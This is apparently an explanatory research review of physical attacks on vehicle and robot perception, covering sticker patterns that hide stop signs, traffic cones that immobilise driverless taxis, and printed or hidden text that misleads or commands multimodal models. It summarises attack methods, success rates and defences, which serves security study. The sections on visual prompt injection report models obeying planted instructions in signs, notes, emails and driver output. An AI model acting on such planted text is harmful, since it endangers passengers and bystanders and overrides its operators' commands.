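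Wang and colleagues also point out that the calculated 12.6 per cent is close to the 6.67 per cent they measured. This is weak evidence for the calculation, because only the averages are similar. The calculation gives each of the three methods a roughly 11 to 15 per cent chance of success, whereas in the tests on cars the attacks always failed in 28 combinations and always succeeded in two.

The team calls memory only a potential major factor and does not establish why one car's stop-sign function was so much weaker than research models. It suggests that the manufacturer may have tuned the detector to avoid false alarms, or may still have been using an older model because cars take a long time to develop. Either could make a detector more likely to miss a sign that looks unusual, so stickers of similar size with no computed pattern might also have hidden the stop sign from that car. The test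 could not rule this out because it compared the altered signs only with unaltered ones. If such stickers also worked, the weakness would have little to do with optimised patterns, and exploiting it would take much less skill.

### Three runs, in sunshine, at 5 mph

With only three runs per combination, the true success rates are very uncertain. A pattern that works 63 per cent of the time would still fail all three runs about one time in 20, so at 95 per cent confidence three failures rule out only success rates above about 63 per cent. By the same calculation, three successes rule out only rates below about 37 per cent.

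The failures are stronger evidence when taken together. All 54 runs on three of the cars failed. If the runs were independent, that would be unlikely with an average success rate above about 5 per cent on those cars. Individual patterns could still succeed considerably more often than the average.

Wang and colleagues argue that more runs would probably not have changed much, because each run already includes many separate looks at the sign and the three runs always agreed. But repeated runs with the same print, in the same light and on the same afternoon will tend to give similar results, and they do not show what would happen on a wet evening. The tests took place only on sunny afternoons, and light can matter. In a later experiment on research models, a false stop sign registered in 85.4 per cent of frames in sunshine but only 47.8 per cent at night, although a false speed limit sign registered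 almost equally often in both.

The low test speed may have made hiding a sign look harder than it would be on a road, if the memory explanation is right. For safety, the team drove at 5 mph, the limit on the car park roof. At that speed, a car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres before a sign, compared with just over two seconds at 30 mph. If the car needs one second to store a sign, and a pattern works with probability 0.9 in each second, the formula gives a 24 per cent chance of hiding the sign at 5 mph and a 79 per cent chance at 30 mph. However, faster driving also exposes the camera to more blur and vibration, which could weaken a pattern. The printed signs that Morgulis and colleagues tested at up to 70 km/h kept working, but those were altered to be misread, not to disappear.

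The four-car study did not test whether a car would misread one speed limit as another, which was the error in the McAfee test. A car's memory of signs would affect this error differently from the ones the study tested. The car would show either its first or its last reading of the sign, depending on whether later readings replace earlier ones. Nobody outside the manufacturers seems to know which rule each car follows.

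Map data also cannot explain why attacks failed in the car park, because no map could have included signs that the researchers had just put up. On a public road, a car that checked its camera against a map might notice a missing stop sign. But for 12 of the 13 brands with sign recognition, including all those tested, Wang's team found no evidence that the cars combine the camera with another source.

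### Making signs appear: later results

The highest success rate on cars since then comes from the other kind of attack. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* reported that two production cars recognised printed sheets as real signs in 97 per cent of runs. Chen Ma and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the four-car test, tried false speed limit signs and, on one car, a false warning of children crossing, with ten runs in each scenario. Between runs, they moved the car away to clear its memory.

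This is consistent with the 6.67 per cent, because the earlier test hid real signs and the later one made false signs appear, which should be much easier according to the memory formula. The agreement gives the formula only weak support, because the method also differed. Ma and colleagues used a new technique that transferred between research models far better than older techniques did, and they say they do not yet understand why. A strong pattern could have worked well even on a car with no memory.

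Their test has several of the same limits. It covered two cars and two kinds of sign on one sunny afternoon, and a passenger judged success by looking at the display. No car braked or changed speed. In a simulator, a car stopped unnecessarily in all ten runs with a false stop sign, while sheets made by two older methods never caused a stop. Only 41 per cent of the 121 people the team surveyed thought its sheets looked like something they might see in daily life, so many drivers would probably notice one.

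Other recent work is further removed from cars on sale. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) reports experiments with models trained on German and American signs, in which the hardest change to achieve was making a model read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. *Off the Rails* (2026) covers newer end-to-end driving models and patterns that are not signs. In one recorded drive, a pattern computed to cause a collision succeeded against all four models, but across the full set of recordings the effect on at least one of them was small. A random pattern had no systematic effect in the single drive, which suggests that an unskilled person couldn't improvise an effective one. None of this research concerns signs with written instructions to a multimodal model, like those in the Santa Cruz experiments.

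### Manufacturers and misuse

Car makers have said little in public about these findings. McAfee told Tesla and Mobileye, which makes the camera, in autumn 2019, about three months before it planned to publish. Both companies welcomed the research, but neither announced plans to fix the cameras already on the road. Mobileye said newer versions of the camera dealt with the problem. Such improvements reach drivers slowly because people keep their cars for years, and McAfee noted that many Teslas still had the vulnerable version.

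Wang and colleagues told the manufacturers of all four cars about their results and agreed not to reveal which car was which. They do not report any changes by the manufacturers. The secrecy makes it harder for an attacker to choose a target, but owners of the car that missed the stop sign cannot find out that they are affected, and other researchers cannot check whether a software update has fixed the problem.

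There seems to be no published account of anyone altering a road sign to mislead a production car outside research, which fits the practical difficulties. Someone who printed a pattern from a paper would not know which cars it worked on and would usually see no effect. On most cars, a successful attack would keep an icon from appearing on the dashboard, and the driver could still see the stop sign. In 2020 McAfee described its own work as "highly academic" but still thought that someone could feasibly use such a method to cause harm.

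The lack of cases may be partly due to how hard they are to spot, since a crash investigator would check the sign only if they already suspected it. A record of what the camera detected would therefore matter to anyone deciding who was liable.

For now, hiding a sign with a published pattern is not a reliable low-skill method against cars on sale. Computing the pattern takes expertise, and a ready-made copy would probably fail on a car chosen at random. False signs are a more serious concern, because one technique produced sheets that worked on both cars tested. If copies of such sheets circulated and worked on other makes, using one would take no skill.

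### A test that would settle the question

To find out how often published patterns work, researchers would have to test more cars at ordinary road speeds on a closed track, with both hidden and false signs and many more runs. If a pattern fails 29 times in a row, its true success rate is probably below 10 per cent, and 59 failures in a row lower that limit to about 5 per cent. Wang and colleagues estimated that 30 runs per sign would take at least ten hours, during which the light would change completely. Researchers could allow for this by spreading the runs over several days, mixing the signs in random order and recording the conditions each time, which would also let them measure the effect of the light.

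A test should compare each altered sign with an unaltered sign and with one that has stickers of the same size but no computed pattern. The second comparison would show whether the expert's computation matters or whether the sign reader is simply bad at handling damaged signs. Someone with no training should put up the ready-made copies, because experts may adjust things without noticing.

The memory explanation needs a more direct test. Researchers could show a car with memory an altered stop sign for one second, from one distance at a time, then cover the sign and drive past. If the pattern hid the sign in most of these single looks but failed during a normal approach, memory would be the likely reason. If it failed in single looks too, the pattern does not work on that car's detector. Manufacturers could find out more quickly because they can log the detector's output in every frame, while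 outside researchers see only the dashboard.

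## Traffic cones and other props against driverless taxis

Driverless taxis have been a much easier target than the sign-reading systems in cars sold to the public. Protesters and vandals have repeatedly stopped them on public streets with ordinary traffic cones.

### Why an everyday object stops a cautious car

A traffic cone normally marks ground that drivers should keep off, such as a trench or a crash scene. When a driverless taxi's perception system detects a cone, the planning software looks for a path around it. If no path seems safe, the car comes to a stable stop and waits, a fallback that engineers call a minimal risk condition. A human driver would probably notice that there were no roadworks and move the cone, but a driverless taxi has to wait until someone comes.

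Somebody who puts a cone there on purpose has therefore produced the right behaviour at the wrong time.

Engineers make driverless cars so cautious because a needless stop does far less harm than hurting someone. Let p be the chance that driving on would hurt someone, H the harm if it did, and S the harm from a needless stop. Stopping is the better choice when pH > (1 − p)S, or equivalently when p > S / (H + S). If hurting someone is 100,000 times as bad as stopping for nothing, the car should stop whenever the risk exceeds about one in 100,000. That ratio is only an illustration, but any plausible one gives a very low threshold, so it takes little to make a car stop.

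Ziwen Wan, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, found that ordinary objects on the road can make driving software halt or swerve. In KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*, a report by the American broadcaster NPR, Wan says developers make the software cautious because a safety violation would be so serious, so it may not drive normally even when it is safe to do so. Wan worked with open-source data, so the findings may not apply exactly to commercial taxis. Waymo and Cruise, the two companies then running driverless taxis in San Francisco, did not answer NPR's questions about why cones disabled their cars.

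### San Francisco, 2023

The best-known incidents are Safe Street Rebel's protests in the summer of 2023. NPR reported "dozens" over a few months, a rough figure that covers only one group. Waymo had about 100 cars on the streets at any time, while General Motors' Cruise had 100 by day and 300 by night.

The activists NPR watched made sure the car was empty, and it then stayed where it was until someone removed the cone. A Cruise spokesperson told Taylor (2023), in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*, that the protests had made little difference to the company's fleet, but that obstructing the cars risked causing congestion for residents.

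In August 2023 the state regulator voted 3 to 1 to let both companies carry passengers at all hours, so the protests did not stop the expansion. They did attract attention, and one organiser told NPR that the group had wanted "a funny image that could captivate people".

### Denver, 2026

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Denver on 1 September 2026, according to the Vietnamese newspaper VnExpress (*Robotaxi bị chặn đường, ném trứng*, 2026). Much of the coverage of a man who trapped its taxis there is based on a police report that the *Denver Post* described in late November. According to the police, he stopped his own car in front of the taxis, boxed them in with cones and threw eggs at them, sometimes without leaving his seat. In some cases he then drove off and left the taxi stuck in the road.

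The accounts agree on about 30 eggings but not on who counted them. Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, attributes the number to the police. A *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026) attributes it to Waymo and adds that a company investigator reported seven of the cases to the police. VnExpress also says the investigator logged 30 cases but sought prosecution over only seven. The most likely explanation is that the police report repeats Waymo's own count, which nobody seems to have checked independently. The seven eggings that Tangermann dates to October are probably the seven that Waymo reported. None of these accounts makes clear how many of the 30 involved cones.

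The $2,000 cost is also uncertain, because Tangermann gives it as the total for all the incidents, while Stumpf writes that Waymo paid "up to $2,000" to clean the cars. If $2,000 is the total for 30 eggings, each one cost about $67 on average. Waymo also had to withdraw the cars for cleaning, and the figure does not appear to include lost fares. None of the cars suffered permanent damage.

The taxi probably stopped largely because the man's own car was blocking the lane. A human driver would also have had to stop, but could have reversed out, or moved the cones once the man had gone.

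### How the incidents compare with the miles driven

Waymo's cars have driven more than 270 million miles without a driver and add about 4 million a week, according to Stumpf. At that rate, the fleet would have covered about 48 million miles in the 12 weeks between the Denver launch and the first press reports. That is 1.6 million miles for each egging, so the problem looks tiny by that measure.

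But nearly all of those miles were in other cities. TNW (2026), a technology news site, mentions a recall of nearly 4,000 Waymo cars, which suggests that each car drives very roughly 1,000 miles a week. If 100 of them were in Denver, they would have driven about 1.2 million miles in the 12 weeks and been egged once every 40,000 miles, which is 40 times the rate for the whole fleet. The figure of 100 cars is an assumption, but the local rate was almost certainly much higher than the national one.

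Mileage is a natural measure for accidents because every extra mile brings another chance of one. Deliberate obstruction depends more on how many people want to do it, and in Denver one man may account for the whole total. Individuals have caused such trouble before. *Not Everyone in Arizona Is a Fan of Waymo's Self-Driving Vans* (The Truth About Cars, 2021) describes a man who followed Waymo's vans all day in 2020 and egged several of them, and a Jeep driver who had earlier tried to bully the vans off the road. If the number of such people stays the same while the fleet grows, the rate per mile falls, although nothing has improved for the passengers and streets they target.

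People have to be there in person, which limits the damage, since someone with a few cones can stop only one or two cars at a time. Thirty eggings in 12 weeks is about one every three days.

### People inside the car and people behind it

The San Francisco activists and the Denver man are both on record as stopping cars, but the most serious published cases involve a person standing in the way. In January 2026 Doug Fulop was riding through San Francisco in a Waymo with two other passengers when a man punched its windows, tried to lift it and threatened to kill them for "giving money to a robot". The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026) points out that a human taxi driver would have driven away. Waymo's cars stop when someone is close by.

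The attack lasted six minutes. Fulop called the emergency number and Waymo's support line, whose staff would neither let him drive the car nor tell it to move while a person was standing nearby. The Autopian's *Waymo Incident That Trapped Harassed Passengers In Car* reports that the car drove away only when the attacker had moved far enough from it. The same article describes a 2024 case in which a man stopped a Waymo to harass the woman inside. In July 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reported that another passenger had been left in danger while somebody vandalised the car.

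These passengers faced a risk that the cleaning bill does not measure, and a person's body was enough to hold the car. A cone could do the same, although there seems to be no published case of an attacker using one to trap passengers. The San Francisco group reduced this risk by choosing empty cars, but there is no reason to expect a stranger with worse intentions to follow that rule.

A stationary taxi can also harm other road users by blocking emergency crews, even when nobody intends it. San Francisco's police and fire departments counted 55 incidents in six months of 2023 in which driverless cars got in the way of rescue work, including by blocking fire station driveways, running over hoses and failing to move for emergency crews. Over a longer period, from May 2022, the fire department alone logged 66 incidents involving the vehicles. Protesters do not appear to have caused any of these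 incidents, so they should not be added to the count of coned cars.

In those months, there were about as many recorded cases of driverless taxis obstructing emergency crews through ordinary errors as there were cars disabled by protesters. Barmann reports that San Francisco's mayor contacted the state after Waymos worsened traffic jams on 4 July 2026. Malfunctions may therefore matter at least as much as misuse to anyone planning for blocked streets.

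### When a car fails to stop

Driverless taxis do not always stop for cones. In May 2026 a Waymo carrying Elliot Slade entered a construction zone on a highway near San Francisco. According to ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), Slade said the car "went through the cones and then sped up", and police followed it. In September another Waymo drove into a farmers' market in Denver, according to TechSpot's *A driverless Waymo car wandered into a farmers market* (2026). Nobody had tried to mislead either car. Because the software can drive through cones as well as stop for them unnecessarily, a cone is not a dependable way to stop a taxi, and nobody has published a success rate for it.

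The best-known test of a prop that makes a car keep going is in the video *Can You Fool A Self Driving Car?* (2025). Mark Rober, a YouTuber and former NASA engineer, drove a Tesla Model Y using Autopilot, Tesla's basic driver assistance system, towards a wall painted to look like the road continuing ahead. The car drove through the wall, while a test car with lidar stopped. A good painting can look nearly the same to a camera as an open road, but lidar measures the distance to a surface whatever is painted on it.

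Viewers quickly criticized the design of the test. Rober had used Autopilot instead of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, and the comparison car came from Luminar, which makes lidar. The footage also seemed to show Autopilot switching off just before the impact, but this is a weaker objection because a system that switches off that late has already failed to brake in time. The criticism of the choice of system was fair, and other people could test it.

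Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, soon ran a similar test with Full Self-Driving. A Model Y with Tesla's older on-board computer did not brake for the wall, but a Cybertruck with the newer one stopped. This shows that a car relying on cameras can detect such a wall, but the two vehicles also ran different versions of the software, so it is unclear which change helped. Both YouTubers' tests were informal and had very few runs, so neither test gives a usable failure rate.

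A painted wall is hardly a low-skill method of sabotage. It costs money, takes time to build and blocks the road for everybody, including drivers who would report it. The result matters more for the choice of sensors. Waymo's taxis carry lidar and radar as well as cameras. Tesla's driverless taxis rely on cameras, so another sensor is less likely to catch an error by the camera software.

### Replies from the operators, and what they cost

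Cameras are the operators' most visible deterrent, since every taxi films its surroundings and the company can pass the footage to the police. This has had limited effect in Denver. The police have photographs and video of the man and traced the car to a company that leases vehicles to drivers for Lyft, a rival taxi service, but reports in late November still described him as unidentified.

Remote staff are more useful once a car is stuck. PERF's *The Future of Autonomous Vehicles and Policing* (2025), from an American police research organisation, describes a Waymo hotline that emergency crews can call at any hour. Staff can unlock a car and let an officer drive it. Lieutenant William White of the Austin police said cars "freeze" when officers close a street unexpectedly, and that getting someone to move them can take a long time while traffic builds up. Companies can also geofence areas,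 which means marking them as places the cars must avoid. This works for a planned event but is little use against a man who drives around looking for taxis.

The obvious remedy is to change the software, but it is also the most dangerous remedy to get wrong. The car in the earlier calculation, which stops at a risk of one in 100,000, could be set to stop only at one in 10,000. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the fleet met 10,000 situations a week between those two thresholds, with an average risk of one in 30,000. If the cars drove on every time, they would hurt somebody about once every three weeks, or about four people in the 12 weeks that saw 30 eggings. A change meant to prevent a rare nuisance could therefore cause regular injuries.

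Waymo's cars already make errors of this kind. Hoodline (2026), a local news site citing the motoring site Autoblog, reported allegations that the cars had passed stopped school buses at least 19 times before a software recall, and again afterwards. Nicole Jones, a deputy chief of the San Francisco police, told PERF that after a motorcycle officer stopped a Waymo, the car drove around the officer into a lane kept clear for a motorcade.

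A narrower change would treat objects and people differently. If a cone is in the way and nobody is near, a remote worker could check the cameras and approve a path around it. The worker might sometimes misjudge a cone that guards a real hole, but could take time to decide, and the car could move off slowly. This would shorten many obstructions without making the car drive less cautiously around pedestrians.

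It would not have helped Fulop, because the attacker was standing next to the car. The Autopian asks whether a taxi may endanger an attacker to protect its passengers. The law sets standards for human drivers who act in self-defence, but it is unclear whether those standards could apply to a machine. The article argues that the public, not the companies, should decide this. Until that happens, staying put and calling for help is probably the safer default for the car, although its passengers then depend on how soon help arrives.

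## Printed words that multimodal models believe or obey

Multimodal models can read text as well as recognise objects, so words in view of the camera can mislead them in two ways. In a typographic attack, a written word makes the model misidentify an object, for example when someone labels it with the name of something else. In a visual prompt injection, the model treats a written sentence as an instruction, even though its writer has no authority to instruct the model.

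A model that believes a misleading label is wrong about what is there, while a model that obeys a printed instruction may have read every word correctly. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots run by large AI models, describes the second failure as a problem of "semantic authority". The software can work out what a text means but has no reliable rule for what that text is allowed to change. The two failures can overlap, because a model may accept a sign's false claim about the scene and then act on it.

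### Why models that read have both weaknesses

Researchers first saw the problem in CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures and the text that went with them on the web. One of CLIP's two networks turns a picture into a list of numbers, v, and the other turns a phrase into a list of the same length, t. Training moves the lists closer together for a picture and its own caption, and further apart for mismatched pairs. To name an object, a program computes the similarity (v · t) / (|v| |t|) for each candidate phrase and picks the highest-scoring one.

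A word written in the scene can therefore pull v towards the phrase for that word and compete with the object's appearance. In 2021 Goh and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a handwritten label could make CLIP name an object after the label. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) quotes the OpenAI team's description of this as "reading first, looking later".

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for where CLIP models process written words by testing how well a simple classifier could identify the object and the word from each layer of several models. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. By the last layer, the classifier could identify the word more than 99 per cent of the time. A small set of attention heads, the components that pass information between parts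 of the picture, carried the information about the word.

Many multimodal models join an image network of this kind to a language model, so they can inherit the weakness. Their readiness to obey comes instead from later training on typed instructions. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) gave six models two conflicting instructions, one typed and one inside an image. Each model followed either instruction nearly every time when it received only that one. When given both, the models were between 2 and 300 times as likely to follow the typed instruction as the one in the image, depending on the model.

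The team attributes the gap to training, in which models receive orders as typed text and pictures as things to describe. The gap was largely absent in models that had not yet had instruction training, and it shrank when the team trained models further on harmless instructions inside images. A company that teaches a robot to follow written notices may therefore unintentionally weaken this protection.

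Poor reading no longer protects multimodal models from printed words meant to mislead or instruct them. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) tested six recent models on 300 images with two layers of text. With detailed instructions, every model transcribed at least 94 per cent of the sharply outlined phrases exactly, compared with 99.7 per cent for human readers.

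### Handwritten labels and 99 models

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of typographic attacks with real objects. Nine people photographed 660 kinds of object, each with a handwritten note bearing an unrelated word, which gave 1,162 pictures. The team also made a copy of each picture with the word covered up, to isolate the word's effect on a model's answers. The model had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note.

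Across 99 models of the CLIP type, the labels lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points, though OpenAI's version of one design lost about 65. Another design got between 68 and 92 per cent of the labelled pictures right, depending on which of ten collections of pictures it was trained on.

The team tested chat-type models separately from the 99 models. The weakest chat-type model lost 59 points, Claude Sonnet 4 lost 8.18 and GPT-4o only 2.67. Several of the chat-type models shared the same image network, which on its own chose correctly for 34 per cent of the labelled pictures. It reached 58 per cent when joined to a small or medium-sized language model and 85 per cent with a much larger one. Larger models did not always do better, since the middle version of Google's Gemma 3 did worse than the smallest.

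The test also made the attack easier by offering the wrong answer as one of only two options. A model asked an open question might ignore the word, or mention both the word and the object. A third set of pictures had the words added by computer, and these misled the CLIP-type models in about 43 per cent of cases, compared with 31 per cent for handwriting. The researchers consider the two close enough for digital tests to stand in for real ones, but for CLIP-type models a rate from edited pictures probably overstates the effect of a handwritten note.

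### A robot that fetches the wrong thing

Iranmanesh and Liu tested whether a printed label could make a simulated household robot mistake another object for its target and act on that mistake. The robot had to find a named object, pick it up and carry it to another place. With the label added, it picked up the wrong object in 40 of 59 usable runs (67.8 per cent).

In 37 of those 40 runs it picked up the label. In the other three it picked up a knife that partly hid the label. The robot stores what it recognises in a three-dimensional map of the home, so a single error could last. In several runs it recorded the label as its target, explored for a few more seconds, then used the stored location to return and fetch it.

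The attack works through the CLIP similarity score described above. The robot accepted an object as its target if the score reached 0.28. Correct objects scored between 0.28 and 0.30, and other objects between 0.17 and 0.25. The label scored in the same range as the correct object, so no threshold could separate the two.

The 67.8 per cent figure does not measure the risk in a real home, because Iranmanesh and Liu had made the robot open to the attack. The original robot recognised objects with a detector that does not react to written words, and they added CLIP to it to represent other designs. They did first confirm the weakness in a separate navigation robot that uses CLIP.

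The 59 runs also come from a set of 1,199. Without any label, the robot completed only 10 of these tasks and reached the final placing step in another 49. Excluding the rest was sound, because the label could not have caused failures that would have happened anyway. But a robot that fails to complete more than 99 per cent of its tasks without a misleading label is far from being a product, and a more capable one might handle labels better or worse.

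### CHAI and the signs that a search found

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes in full the Santa Cruz experiments on robots that read signs. First, a language model proposes short texts, the target model responds to pictures that contain them, and the language model uses the results to propose better ones. Then an optimiser tries the surviving texts in different visual forms and concentrates on the combinations that work best.

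The attacks targeted GPT-4o and InternVL, an open model small enough to run on a local computer. The results below, from a revised version of the paper, are the percentages of cases in which the model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

| Test | Pictures | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone tracking a car | Simulator | 0 | 92.0 | 14.5 | 92.5 |
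| Driving decisions | Road photographs, sign added digitally | 6.2 | 81.8 | 29.4 | 54.7 |
| Drone emergency landing | Simulator | 0 | 72.8 | 15.5 | 66.4 |
| Small vehicle, printed sign (two set-ups) | The vehicle's own camera | 4.3 | 87.8 and 92.5 | 17.4 | 54.3 and 42.1 |

The paper's summary gives 95.5 per cent for tracking, slightly more than the rates in its own results. The landing figure is now higher than the 68.1 per cent that the university announced. InternVL gave the attacker's preferred driving answer 29.4 per cent of the time even without a sign, and the sign added about 25 points. The claim of at least 87 per cent on a real vehicle holds only for GPT-4o.

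The highest rate comes from the tracking test, where the software proposes several cars and the model decides which one fits a description. The sign made the model accept the wrong car, which is a typographic attack and does not show that the model obeys printed instructions. The driving test and the small vehicle come closer to a visual prompt injection. In one explanation from the small vehicle, GPT-4o noted that moving forward could cause a collision but still told the vehicle to go because of the sign.

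Most of these tests involve a single decision about a picture. The team also ran the landing task in a simulator, with a drone that kept looking as it flew. The drone chose the unsafe roof in 92 per cent of runs with the sign and the safe roof in every run without it. This makes it less likely that the effect depends on one lucky view.

### How much skill the signs took

In the paper's illustrations, two plain signs failed to make GPT-4o drive on while people were crossing. One of them worked after the researchers changed its appearance but not its words. This suggests that holding up a sign is not enough. These are single examples, but the researchers also measured how much each stage contributed.

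When the search chose the words and their appearance was basic, GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer in 25.5 per cent of landing cases, 66.2 per cent of driving cases and 86.5 per cent of tracking cases. When the appearance was optimised but the search did not choose the words, the rates were 6.3, 58.3 and 0 per cent. Most of the expertise therefore goes into finding the words, which are also the easiest part to copy.

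The distinction between designing an attack and using one therefore matters here. The search needs programming, paid access to the models and many attempts, so it is not low-skill. It also assumes that the attacker knows the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Burbano and colleagues argue that product documents often reveal such prompts, or that the prompts leak, but an ordinary passer-by would rarely have one.

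Using a finished sign could take little skill if the sign works on targets it was not designed for. The signs did nearly as well on pictures that the search had never used, with success rates of 71 to 91 per cent for GPT-4o. But they were tested only on the model they were designed for, so the experiments do not show how well they would work against another.

*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) drops some of these assumptions. Its attacker does not know what the user has asked and cannot test attacks on the deployed system. The paper reports success rates of 70 to 98 per cent across ten models in simulated surroundings, and more than 80 per cent with a camera on a real ground vehicle. These results weaken the argument that keeping the system prompt secret will protect a robot. But the method still involves testing candidate texts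 on models beforehand and computing where to place them, so the results are little evidence of what an untrained person could do alone.

### Plain notes without a search

Notes that people write without an automated search are a better test of how little skill an attack needs. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 such notes for *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*. They photographed each printed note on a table where a robot arm was supposed to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets. They then gave the photographs to three models, each with one of three versions of the operator's command, and asked what the arm should do, without moving an arm.

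GPT-4o did what the note's writer wanted in 27.0 per cent of trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29.4 per cent and Qwen3-VL-32B in 5.0 per cent. Harmless notes never produced such errors. A quarter of the notes never worked on any model, while a few worked nearly every time on two of them, so an attacker would not know in advance whether a particular note would work.

The study's 5,670 trials repeat each question ten times, with the models set to vary their answers as little as possible, so the number of distinct cases is closer to 567, or 189 per model.

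The researchers also read the explanations that the models gave. In 99.9 per cent of successful attacks, the explanation mentioned the note, so they could split the success rate into two factors:

success rate ≈ P(the model mentions the note) × P(it complies, given that it mentions it)

GPT-4o mentioned the note at a rate of 0.351 and yielded to it in 0.767 of those cases, for an attack success rate of about 0.27. Gemini mentioned the note more often (0.521) but yielded less often once it had (0.564), for a success rate of about 0.29. Qwen had the lowest rates on both measures, 0.242 and 0.207, for a success rate of 0.05. Two models with almost the same attack success rate can thus need different remedies.

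Giving the robot a fuller command did not help. Gemini's rate rose from 21.3 per cent when the operator just named a destination to 41.2 per cent when the command spelled out the whole sorting rule, probably because a note can alter a rule once it is stated. Detailed instructions may therefore make the robot easier to mislead than vague ones.

These notes required no knowledge of machine learning and almost no money, so they count as low-skill wherever a stranger can reach the workspace. But they failed about 70% of the time or more, against models that their makers have since replaced.

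### Newer models

Tests on models from 2026 show a widening difference between manufacturers. Zhang and colleagues hid instructions in documents and gave the documents to ten models as typed text or as images. With images, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 never carried out the hidden instructions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 55.4 per cent of cases and Grok 4.3 in 64.3 per cent. With typed text, Gemini and Grok did so in close to 100 per cent of cases.

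The rate of zero there applies only to seven fixed templates. When the researchers let automated attackers and human experts adapt to two smaller models, the worst-case rates on images rose from zero to 17.8 per cent for GPT-5.4 mini and 10.7 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. An unskilled person's attacks would be more like the fixed templates than the experts' attacks, which is mildly reassuring. However, the images were clean digital pages, and the models were reading documents, not steering machines.

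In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini on typographic attacks. With no defence, it answered 99.1 per cent correctly on the handwritten SCAM pictures. Its accuracy fell to 54.8 per cent on pictures with misleading text that an AI had written to suit each question. Crude labels have little effect on a good model, but labels tailored to the question can still mislead it.

The most worrying recent result involves digital text rather than printed words. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) let three models, including GPT-6-Astra, steer a robot arm through Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The arm was simulated in most tests. In some tasks, the researchers hid instructions in emails, software updates or the output of the robot's own driver. The models carried out these instructions in nine or ten of eleven tasks (82 to 91 per cent) and never refused or asked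 for confirmation.

This is hard to reconcile with the near-zero rates for GPT-5.5, even allowing for the small number of tasks. The most likely explanation is a difference in what the hidden text asked for. An instruction to do something unrelated stands out, whereas false technical information about the robot looks relevant to the task. If so, a believable notice could mislead a model that ignores an obvious order. Nobody seems to have tested the GPT-6 models with printed notices.

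### Defences and what they cost

Blocking all text is the simplest defence. Samarakoon and colleagues detected the text in each picture and painted over it before the model saw it, and none of 5,400 attacks succeeded. But the robot can then no longer read a shelf number or a medicine label. Telling the model to ignore any writing in view requires no extra call. It cut the attack success rate to 0.3 per cent for Gemini but only to 6.7 per cent for GPT-4o. Making a second call for each decision, in which the same model checks the plan, cut the rates to between 0 and 4.1 per cent.

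A robot among people can't simply ignore signs, because many of them are there for its safety. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) point out in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* that the same instruction to turn might guide a car round a roadblock, direct it to a car park the driver doesn't want to enter, or lead it into danger, depending on where it appears. A filter that looks only at the words can't tell these cases apart.

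The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5, with both helpful and misleading signs. The models often made little use of either kind, and those with better spatial perception tended to give misleading signs more weight than helpful ones. Six existing defences rejected useful signs along with misleading ones. The researchers' own design, which separates perception from decision-making, kept more than 95 per cent of the helpful signs, and misleading ones succeeded only about 3 per cent of the time. Using several components for each decision takes extra time, which may be a problem in a moving vehicle.

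Dyslexify, the method from Hufe and colleagues, switches off the attention heads that carry written words. This improved accuracy on pictures with written labels on them by up to 22.06 per cent and reduced it by less than one per cent on a standard set of ordinary pictures. The method needs no retraining and affects at most about a tenth of the heads. But it requires access to the inside of the model, which buyers of commercial models do not have, and it deliberately makes the model worse at reading. That trade-off makes sense for a system that examines skin lesions but not for a delivery robot.

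QuISE works from outside the model. It finds text that might influence the answer and replaces it with irrelevant words in two different versions of the picture. If the model gives the same answer to both versions, QuISE uses that answer. Otherwise it keeps the original answer. Across four models, this corrected 67.9 to 75.0 per cent of the errors that attacks had caused, and turned 0.5 to 1.1 per cent of correct answers into wrong ones.

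The second edited picture helps the model keep reading legitimate text. A test model kept 40 per cent of its normal performance on questions that require reading when it had one edited picture, and about 80 per cent when it had two. Losing a fifth is still a lot for a machine that depends on signs, and each answer takes several calls to the model. QuISE and Dyslexify also address mistaken recognition. Neither was tested against a sentence that a robot might take as an order.

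Checking who wrote a sign would deal with printed orders more directly. Burbano and colleagues note that this works in a home with a few known residents but not on a public street, where a stranger directing traffic round an accident may have a good reason to hold up a sign. They conclude that the machine has to judge whether an instruction suits its situation and task. This is a reasonable aim, but nobody has shown how to do it reliably. A collision check that the language model cannot override would at least limit the physical harm from a wrong judgement.

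### Whether such models control anything yet

This matters only where a system acts on a multimodal model's answer. The sign readers in the four-car test have a much narrower job and probably could not interpret a written sentence. Burbano and colleagues say the same of simpler perception systems in general.

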